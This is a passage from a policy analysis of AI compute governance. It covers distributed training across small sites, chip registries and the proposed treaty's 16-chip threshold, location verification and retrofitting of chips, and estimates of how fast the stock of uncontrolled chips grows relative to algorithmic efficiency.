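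Many of the best recent models are far larger. A mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 needs memory for all its weights, not only those it uses for each token. A model of that size needs about 135 H100s at every site, and one the size of LongCat-2.0 needs 320. This largely prevents small sites from training mixture-of-experts models, the design that has done most to make training cheaper.

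Researchers have worked around the memory limit by splitting a model's layers between machines on unreliable networks. But those machines have to exchange intermediate results at every step, which brings back much of the traffic that DiLoCo avoids.

Sites also drop out. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B at some point, but the average round used changes from only 16.9. Participation was low enough that the developers had to lengthen their training schedule. They also had to check every contribution, because a stranger might submit useless changes or copy someone else's. A single owner with several sites wouldn't have to guard against such cheating, but would still have to bring a site up to date after a long failure. In Google's system, this means sending data about three times the size of the model, which takes about an hour for 72 billion weights at 1 gigabit per second.

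Adding more sites brings diminishing returns. Google's researchers saw slightly worse results with 16 groups of chips than with eight, although they expect larger models and longer training to reduce the difference. Charles and colleagues also fitted a single formula for loss to all their DiLoCo results:

loss ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

N is the number of weights and M is the number of sites. The training data was increased in proportion to N, so computation grows with N². The formula then implies that M equal sites do the work of about M^0.76 such sites combined in one place. Eight sites do the work of about five, and 100 do the work of about 34.

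This is probably too pessimistic for large models, since eight sites did better than that with 2.4 billion weights. It is also a long extrapolation, because no run in the fit had more than eight sites. Still, it gives a rough idea of how many sites with 16 H100s each a 100-day training run would need at 40 percent utilization:

| Training run | Sites needed if nothing is lost | Sites needed by the formula |
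|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 18 | 45 |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as for GPT-4 | 370 | 2,300 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,800 | 18,000 |

The first row is only a little beyond what Covenant-72B demonstrated. Nobody appears to have demonstrated anything close to the other two, and sites of that size couldn't hold the larger models.

### Whether small clusters matter for control

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that distributed training is one of the main ways someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on small, unmonitored clusters. Like Scher, he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and builds on the same treaty proposal. He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. If that weren't enough, governments could lower the size at which monitoring begins, but they would then have to track far more hardware and intrude on far more owners. He would also restrict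 research on distributed training.

Aarne and Petrie are less worried, because they think governments could probably control the most powerful models even if some people had small amounts of unregistered computing power. Barnett himself notes that most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centers.

The results so far support Aarne and Petrie on the most advanced models. The 20 sites that trained Covenant-72B had about 160 chips in total, while the leading developers have hundreds of thousands. Better methods for training across distant sites don't remove that gap, and the leading developers can use them too. Google developed Decoupled DiLoCo partly to use idle chips in distant data centers to train the same model.

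Barnett's concern is better founded if the goal is to keep training below a fixed limit. Training Covenant-72B took about half of the 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose, and its developers published both the method and the model. A memory limit would help only as long as a dangerous model needs more memory than a small site has, and better algorithms could make smaller models dangerous.

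Owners of several medium-sized data centers may benefit most. If an owner has ten sites with 3,000 H100s apiece, each site has enough memory for the largest models in the table, and together they have about as many chips as the 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example needed. By the pessimistic formula, the run would take about 70 percent longer than at a single site. The 4.3 gigabits per second in Charles and colleagues' simulation is within the range that Google's researchers used between regions.

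China is in roughly this position, since it has many chips in total but its biggest known sites are much smaller than America's. Export controls that kept it from building one enormous cluster would therefore hinder it less than it seems. Its total supply of chips would still limit how many such training runs it could do.

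## Finding, registering and retrofitting chips already in use

A government can regain some control over chips after their sale by finding out where they are, recording who has them, and requiring equipment or software that shows what the chips are doing. Finding them has to come first because, as Scher and colleagues point out, inspectors can't verify how an owner uses a chip if they don't know where it is.

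### What records capture

A chip registry is a list of chips with their owners and locations. Seven of the eight treaty proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include one. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates registries as a near-term option, which means they need engineering work but no basic research. A registry is easiest to start at the factory. To register a chip sold in 2023, officials would have to reconstruct its history from serial numbers, sales records and owners' reports.

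A serial number identifies a chip but doesn't show where it is. Nvidia also builds a digital certificate into every data-center GPU, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, a Vietnamese news report. The certificate lets a chip prove its identity over a network. The serial number and certificate are useful mainly if someone recorded who bought that particular chip.

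Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chip makers and from companies that build servers, such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo. They expect that even secret government projects bought chips through channels that left a trace. But the records are most reliable for the first buyer and usually list a company rather than a building.

A duty to report can capture resold chips because it applies to the current owner, and smuggled chips if the owner obeys. An American executive order of October 2023 required cloud providers to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, about the speed of 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The government revoked it in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that such reporting is workable, but nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company tried to deceive the government.

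A registry also depends on authority over the owner, so Washington can't register smuggled chips in China without Beijing's help.

### Why the treaty proposal starts at 16 chips

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose has the most detailed plan for existing chips. Each government would move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility within 120 days. It would also require owners to declare their clusters, and would then submit a register of the chips' location, type, number and connections, plus serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction.

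Large data centers could stay where they are, with monitoring equipment added. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move into shared facilities, but their owners would keep the chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do. Governments could also buy chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who cooperated.

The number 16 comes mainly from the treaty's limits on training. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval, and runs above 10^24 would be illegal. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s would then perform about 1.6 × 10^16 useful operations per second, enough to reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. An undeclared cluster of that size could therefore complete a run that requires approval, but an illegal run would be impractical. With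 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization, reaching 10^24 FLOP would take five years.

The limit also exempts hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They still accept that the limit might have to fall from 16 to eight.

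### Searching from the largest cluster down

Inspectors would begin with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could break the training limit soonest:

| Clusters larger than | Deadline for finding them | Time a cluster of this size needs for 10^24 FLOP | Some of the most useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Satellite images, sales records, inspections |
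| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Sales records, interviews, inspections |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | Owners' reports, interviews, inspections |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | Owners' reports, payments to owners |

The first deadline is realistic only because Scher and colleagues expect governments to have been tracking clusters above 1,000 before the treaty takes effect.

Each deadline falls at about the time the smallest clusters in its group could finish a forbidden run, so it gives less protection against bigger ones. Inspectors have until day 10 to find a cluster of 9,000 H100s, for example, but that cluster could finish the run in less than a day and a half.

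Scher and colleagues estimated how the search would progress by fitting a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large clusters hold much of the total, to data on known AI supercomputers. They found that inspectors would register most chips quickly but would take much longer to register most clusters.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 are all in clusters of between 16 and 300,000, and that the number of clusters above a given size falls about fivefold for each tenfold increase in size. The search would then go as follows:

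| By | Clusters found | Share of all clusters | Share of all computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 300 | 1% | 67% |
| Day 10 | 1,600 | 5% | 86% |
| Day 100 | 8,200 | 28% | 96% |
| Year 2 | 29,500 | 100% | 100% |

After day 100, inspectors would still have to find more than 21,000 small clusters, which together would hold about 800,000 H100-equivalents. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 nuclear facilities. The large number of sites is a good reason to move small clusters into shared buildings.

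The result is sensitive to the assumed distribution. If the number of clusters fell tenfold instead of fivefold, the first day would cover only about a third of the computing power, and nearly a fifth would still be missing after day 100. Data on small clusters are poor because lists of known AI supercomputers mostly contain large ones.

The treaty's 120-day deadline also conflicts with this timetable, which allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100. Owners are supposed to have reported all their clusters by day 100, so the extra time is mainly for finding those that nobody reported. A government could therefore keep to the timetable and still breach the treaty for about 20 months, giving a suspicious rival grounds to accuse it of cheating. Scher and colleagues suggest a separate legal deadline for each cluster size as an alternative, but warn that this might give states more opportunity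 to hide chips.

### Checking a chip's location

Once officials know about a chip, software can help them check that it hasn't moved. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay gives a maximum distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If a chip's reply to a server takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to servers in several places narrow down its location, though generally to a country or region rather than a building. Satellite positioning is less suitable because its signals often can't get through data center walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million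 over several years.

Location tracking works on at least some existing chips. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s, and Google reportedly uses a similar system to track its own TPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) describes a version that Nvidia had developed by December 2025. The software was optional and came first to Blackwell chips, so it isn't clear how many older chips it can cover.

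Nvidia has since made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for AI cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips, so that US export officials can audit them. It announced the requirement on November 30, 2026. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) reports that the software now covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 1.5 percent of the Hopper and Blackwell chips that Epoch AI's model estimates Nvidia had sold by October 2025. Nvidia also plans to check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

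Congress may soon go further. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that in March 2026 a House committee voted 42–0 for a version of the Chip Security Act that accepts some existing security practices instead of forcing manufacturers to use tracking technology. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill in the annual defense package. It had not yet become law.

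Location checks don't let anyone switch off a diverted chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a passage in the bill that rules out requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, plans a stricter proposal for 2027 that would make each advanced chip verify its licence before it connects, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

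### Controlling and monitoring use

Measures that would reveal or limit what a chip does are less developed than location checks:

| Measure | Does it work on chips already in use? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware updates that report location or use | On some, if owners install them | Location reporting is close, but secure records of use need research |
| Licensing circuits built into chips | No | Needs research |
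| Network taps and power sensors | Yes, with access to the site | Much of the equipment is unbuilt or untested |
| Inspectors on site | Yes | Available now |

Firmware is the built-in software that starts and manages a chip. A firmware update could make an existing chip report its location or record its use. H100s already count the operations they perform, but Ansari considers these counters weak protection because engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering.

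Licensing built into the hardware would let a government block the use of a chip after its sale. The chip would periodically need a new digital licence and would stop or slow down without one. Ansari describes a design that spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to stop part of it. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 percent of a chip like the H100, but manufacturers would have to include them from the start. In another scheme, a chip would fall to 1 percent of its normal performance when its licence expired. A firmware version might work on some older chips, though it would be easier to defeat.

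In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose a way to slow a chip down without stopping it. In simulations, restricting on-chip memory reduced performance by up to 80 percent. The method also requires new hardware.

External equipment is a better fit for existing chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps that would copy the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the work the owner had declared. Power meters and other sensors would help inspectors estimate total computation. Inspectors could then repeat parts of the declared work on a trusted cluster and check that the results matched. The strongest network taps would need redesigned hardware around the chips. The proposal covers projects that use thousands of chips for months, not clusters of 16.

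A simpler retrofit is to connect chips with slower cables. Scher and colleagues say this would let the chips run finished models but not train new ones, at least with 2025 algorithms. Training methods that need less communication between chips, such as DiLoCo, weaken that protection.

### How long retrofitting would take

Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated in 2024 how long it would take to develop secure monitoring mechanisms for AI chips. Scher and colleagues read their report as giving two to five years for mechanisms that could withstand a capable state that feared getting caught. They counted those years from late 2025 rather than 2024. Less secure versions might take only months. Ansari reads the same report as giving 18 months to four years for development, followed by four years for the new chips to become widespread. The two readings may refer to different levels of security.

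Scher and colleagues think that retrofitting old chips could take only one to two years if governments were already tracking them. They call this estimate optimistic and don't cite a trial. Including development time, the total is three to seven years. If 5 percent of chips failed each year, between 70 and 86 percent of today's chips would still work at the end of that period, so retrofitting them could still be worthwhile.

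The task would grow during development, because newly sold chips would need the same treatment. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be nearly 16 times as large after three years. Nvidia's location software came much sooner than these estimates might suggest, but it solves an easier problem. It can help show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not whether the owner is training a forbidden model on it.

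### Refusals, weak security and distrust

Owners can refuse updates. Scher and colleagues suggest combining location tracking with important security patches, but they expect this to work mainly on individuals, not on government projects. A supplier can also make tracking a condition of doing business, as Nvidia now does with some cloud companies, but this has little effect on someone who bought secondhand and needs nothing more from Nvidia. Investigators can't use tracking to locate a chip that doesn't respond, although with a good registry they could at least find out who had it last.

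Security built for commercial customers may also fail against a state that has the chips in its possession. Ansari points to Intel's SGX, a system for protecting data inside processors, in which researchers repeatedly found serious flaws. He argues that governance hardware can be breakable as long as inspectors can detect tampering, which is closer to the standard for nuclear inspections. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* similarly argues that imperfect location software could still deter large smuggling operations, which would have to falsify the locations of thousands of chips. Both arguments are convincing when applied to companies that fear penalties, but less so when applied to a government willing to be caught once it has what it wants.

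Some owners have good reasons to refuse stronger controls. Nvidia has called kill switches a "gift" to hackers and hostile actors (Taipei Times, 2025), and China summoned the company over American proposals for tracking chips. A foreign government may reasonably worry that Washington could shut down its data centers during a dispute. Several countries could share the power to disable chips, but Ansari finds that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

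Distrust between the United States and China is a bigger problem for a treaty, because each would suspect the other of hiding chips. Sales records would only partly help, since American companies hold many of the records for Nvidia's chips and Huawei holds those for its own. Each side would need evidence that the other couldn't easily control, such as satellite images, short-notice inspections, and whistleblower reports. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programs and interviews could begin with little preparation, though it is unclear how well they would work if staff were loyal.

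The treaty proposal would start with measures that don't rely on unfinished technology. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the declared chips, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors couldn't verify.

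## Estimates of how fast the controllable share shrinks

Inspectors can check or switch off only the chips they know about, so the effectiveness of even a strict treaty depends on how much hardware they don't know about. The controllable share is the rest of the world's computing capacity. Its size depends on whether control means denying, locating or monitoring chips, because a government can do each of these to a very different amount of hardware.

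### Three versions of the share

Rough figures for the US government at the end of 2025 are:

| Ability | Generous count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | 91%: all chips outside China | 78%: chips that seven American companies own |
| Locate | 78%: outsiders know the owner | 15%: outsiders know the building |
| Monitor | 30%: outsiders have estimated who uses the chips | Close to zero: somebody verifies what the chips do |

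The seven companies are the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI. Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the total, while CoreWeave had about 850,000 H100-equivalents and xAI about 550,000. The US government can order any of the seven to cut off a customer, but it has less control over chips that belong to foreign companies.

The 30 percent comes from Epoch AI's estimates of roughly how much computing power each of five leading AI developers had. The estimates don't cover how the developers used that computing power, and no government appears to verify use for any large part of the stock.

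The share of chips that Washington can deny access to and the share it can track can move in opposite directions. The hyperscalers' part of the total rose from 63 percent in early 2024, which made it easier for Washington to deny access. But in January 2025 Washington revoked the order that required cloud companies to report their largest clusters, losing a source of information about some of the same chips. Nvidia's location software helps officials find chips but doesn't let them switch any off.

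The November 2026 rule on remote access could also raise the share that US officials can deny and lower the share they can locate. If Chinese companies replaced a tenth of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents in their rented training clusters with smuggled hardware, another 120,000 H100-equivalents would be in places US officials couldn't identify.

### Chips without a known owner

*How to Catch a GPU* comes closest to a published count of the uncontrolled stock. It starts from Epoch AI's ownership data, in which 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold have a known corporate owner. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. The paper estimates that investigators could trace much of this too, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

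The figure of one million is a judgment rather than a count, but it seems plausible. Epoch AI says that dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of the remaining Nvidia hardware. Nvidia attributes 15 percent of its 2025 data-center revenue to "sovereign AI", meaning projects to give countries other than the United States their own computing power. If those customers bought the same mix of chips as everyone else, they received more than a million H100-equivalents that year. Tesla has disclosed another 120,000.

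Smuggled chips probably belong in the 3.36 million, because the Chinese figure roughly matches what China bought legally or made itself. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would account for two thirds of the missing million, and the top of its range, 1.6 million, would more than account for all of it. The bookkeeping error that Epoch AI corrected in April 2026 was also about a million, so the data are barely precise enough to establish a figure of this size.

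Knowing the owner doesn't tell inspectors which building to visit. Epoch AI has identified buildings that house only 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. A thorough search by governments would find more, but *How to Catch a GPU* argues that it would run into trouble below about 10,000 H100-equivalents:

- A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooled equipment, which looks out of place on a building of that size.
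- A site with 1,000 can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels.
- A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container, with ordinary commercial air conditioning.

The figure of 10,000 relies heavily on one experiment that used software to recognize data centers in satellite images. The software found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but an owner who is trying to hide a site can also do more to conceal it than the owners in the sample did. The paper concludes that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

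### What a million chips could train

At 40 percent utilization, a million H100s running for 100 days would perform:

10^6 × 4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP

That is about seven times the largest published estimate for any training run as of September 2025, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Four of the eight treaty proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* limit training compute, and this amount exceeds all four limits. They range from 10^24 FLOP, proposed by Scher and colleagues, to 10^27 FLOP, the limit in two of the proposals.

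But the million chips could do this only if somebody pooled them. In one place, they would need about 1.25 gigawatts before cooling, more than all the data centers in the Middle East combined. Under the pessimistic formula for distributed training, chips spread over 100 sites of 10,000 would do the work of about 34 such sites, or 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. Spread over 10,000 sites of 100, they would do less than 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is below the 2025 record, though extrapolating to that many sites is little more than a guess.

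A single hidden cluster is a more realistic danger. With 100,000 H100s, it could perform 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, about 70 percent of the 2025 record for training compute. With 10,000, it could still exceed GPT-4's estimated training compute in the same time.

### Scharre's forecast

Some forecasts look at who will be able to afford large training runs, rather than at the share of chips under control. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a CNAS report, started from an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and $50 million for GPT-4 in 2022. He then extended the trends of the time. The computation in the largest training runs was doubling every 7 months, algorithmic efficiency every 8.4 months, and the computing power a dollar buys every 2.1 years. Because spending can't grow at that rate for long, he also made a projection in which it gradually slows:

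| Largest training run | 2024 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| If trends continue | 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, $280 million | 8.0 × 10^27 FLOP, $3.6 billion |
| If spending growth slows | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, $220 million | 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, $1.2 billion |

These projections imply about 7 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP for 2025. The published record of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP fits the slower projection.

Scharre also estimated that by 2024, a developer with no chips better than those of 2020 could match GPT-4 for about $7 million, and one with the latest chips could do so for about $4 million. DeepSeek-V3, a model at least as capable as the original GPT-4, came out in December 2024. Its final training run cost $5.6 million at an assumed rental price for the chips. That is close to the forecast, although DeepSeek's H800s were much faster than any chip from 2020.

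Scharre was further off on how far behind restricted developers would be. He expected them to match leading models two to three years later, while paying nearly four times as much as others for the same training in 2024 and about ten times as much by 2027. Reports in 2026 put Chinese models only three to nine months behind. But Scharre assumed that export controls would work perfectly, whereas Chinese companies had H800s, smuggled chips and rented ones, and could also train models on the answers of stronger American models. The short gap therefore reflects leaks in the controls as much as problems with his method.

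Training a model with 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $155 million in 2024. He projected that training an equally capable model would cost about $10 million in 2026 and less than $1 million in 2028, when many companies could afford it. His forecast is worth checking again in two years.

A newer forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), estimates how many models will exceed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP through 2028. It models how new releases are distributed by training compute. This helps regulators predict how many models a rule will cover, but it doesn't estimate how many developers could evade the rule.

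None of these works gives a yearly rate at which the controllable share shrinks. Calculating one requires combining separate estimates of leaks, growth and efficiency.

### A combined estimate

The calculation below counts a chip as uncontrolled if the US government can neither deny nor locate it. It begins at the end of 2025 with a stock S0 of 20 million H100-equivalents, of which U0, or 1 million, are uncontrolled. With a yearly growth factor G and a leak rate ℓ, the uncontrolled stock after t years is:

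U(t) = U0 + ℓ · S0 · (G^t − 1)

This is the dilution formula in numbers of chips rather than shares. It ignores chip failures. If 5 percent of chips failed each year, the middle result below would be only about 5 percent lower.

The fixed capability is that of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Training it in 100 days takes N0, or about 145,000 H100s. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of A each year, the number needed falls to:

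N(t) = N0 / A^t

Dividing U(t) by N(t) gives the number of such training runs the uncontrolled stock could support at once, if its owners could pool their chips. At the start, this number is about seven.

The low, middle and high leak rates are the 2025 smuggling estimates as a share of world sales. The middle growth rate is Epoch AI's figure for chip sales since 2024, and the high one is its longer trend since 2022. The low one is roughly what would happen if spending on chips stopped growing after 2026. The efficiency figures are the older estimate of 3, Ho's guess of 10 and Scher's overall view of 20. After three years, at the end of 2028, the results are:

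| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak rate | 1.4% | 3.6% | 9.7% |
| Yearly growth of the stock | 2.0 times | 2.5 times | 3.3 times |
| Yearly efficiency gain | 3 times | 10 times | 20 times |
| **Uncontrolled H100-equivalents** | **3.0 million** | **11.5 million** | **69 million** |
| **Controllable share (95% at the start)** | **98%** | **96%** | **90%** |
| **H100s needed for the training run** | **5,400** | **145** | **18** |
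| **Runs the uncontrolled stock could support** | **550** | **80,000** | **3.8 million** |

The controllable share hardly changes. It rises by 3 percentage points in the low case and falls by just under 5, or about 1.5 a year, in the high case. Yet even in the low case, the uncontrolled chips could support about 80 times as many of these runs at the end as at the start.

The last row is more useful inverted, as the share of all uncontrolled chips that one developer would need to train such a model. That share falls from about a seventh at the start to one in 80,000 by the end of the middle case. The row does not forecast how many people will train such models.

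To find out which input matters most, the next table changes one at a time and leaves the others at their middle values:

| Input | Runs with the low value | Runs with the high value | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak rate | 35,000 | 203,000 | 6 |
| Growth of the stock | 42,000 | 181,000 | 4 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2,200 | 640,000 | 300 |

Efficiency matters far more than the other factors because its effect compounds every year and applies to every chip, old or new. The starting number of uncontrolled chips hardly matters. Replacing the assumed 1 million with either end of Epoch AI's smuggling range, 290,000 or 1.6 million, changes the middle result by only about 6 percent.

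Perfect enforcement would therefore help less than a halt in algorithmic progress. If no more chips leaked after 2025, the original million chips could still support about 6,900 of these runs by the end of 2028. If leaks continued but algorithms stopped improving, the uncontrolled stock could support only about 80. However, governments have practical ways to reduce leaks and much weaker ways to slow research.

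The efficiency figures are the least reliable, especially for a hidden group that has no stronger model to copy and little good training data. The middle case could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

If the goal is instead to keep others behind the leaders, better algorithms no longer affect the estimate, which depends on how the uncontrolled stock compares with the largest training runs of the day. If those runs grow at the rate in Scharre's basic projection, the largest at the end of 2028 will need the equivalent of about 5 million H100s for 100 days. The 11.5 million uncontrolled chips in the middle case could support about two such runs, down from seven at the start. If the largest runs grow only as fast as in his slower projection, the figure is between five and six, so the holders of uncontrolled chips lose ground under both projections.

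### Whether the window is closing

Barnett argues that governments are gradually losing the ability to restrain AI development, even if they later agree that they must. He worries that the number of untracked chips could grow large enough for a dangerous training run while their share stays small, and the combined estimate supports him on this point. He doesn't claim that the share of chips under control is falling.

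He adds that different kinds of failure make each other worse. Untracked chips become more dangerous as algorithms improve and distributed training gets easier. Governments may add to the problem by stockpiling chips before a ban takes effect or refusing to let inspectors into military data centers.

Barnett rates losing track of existing hardware as difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. He considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold, so each year of delay moves another year's production into the harder group. At 2.5-fold growth, each year's production is larger than all the chips that existed before it.

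The hyperscalers' rising share doesn't contradict him, because he is worried about the amount of hardware everyone else has, which also grew quickly. The trend toward concentration may also be ending. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to the hyperscalers, and Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the five companies' share of Nvidia's data-center revenue to 53 percent. Broadcom also plans to sell Google's TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. One quarter is too little to establish a new trend, though, and TPUs sold to Anthropic would still belong to an American company.

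Barnett's other main claim is that nobody can see in advance when the window will close for good. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. Governments may not realize the window has closed until later, so he wants them to act early.

This makes his argument hard to test. If nobody can say where the point is, no amount of smuggling proves that the window has closed, and no amount of concentration proves that it is still open. But some of the steps along the way are measurable. For the 5 × 10^26 FLOP model, the time from the end of 2025 until the training run fits on a smaller cluster is:

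| The run fits on | 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 20 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s, where satellite detection becomes unreliable | 2.4 years | 1.2 years | 11 months |
| 100 H100s, which fit in a shipping container | 6.6 years | 3.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 16 H100s, the limit in the proposed treaty | 8.3 years | 4.0 years | 3.0 years |

These dates depend on how much computation a dangerous model needs, which nobody has measured, but not on how many chips leak or how fast the stock grows. Developers have already trained models with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP without causing a catastrophe, so the danger that worries Barnett presumably requires more. If it takes 100 times as much, every date in the table becomes 4.2 years later at the slowest rate of progress, 2 years later at the middle rate and 1.5 years later at the fastest.

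That uncertainty supports early action only if the action imposes little burden. Several of Barnett's proposals meet that condition, at least compared with halting AI development. Governments would look for existing chip stockpiles, require location checks on new chips and keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. He would also limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent chips instead. That would keep more hardware in large, visible data centers but also give the biggest cloud companies more power over their smaller competitors.

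His case is weaker for governments with more modest goals. He acknowledges that such measures are less useful to a government that accepts much less assurance, such as one that relies on legal liability or companies' own safety reports. A government that only wants to keep its rivals behind has more time, since the uncontrolled stock is shrinking relative to the largest training runs. But if it later decides to keep a particular capability from everyone, it will have to find the chips it previously had no reason to count.
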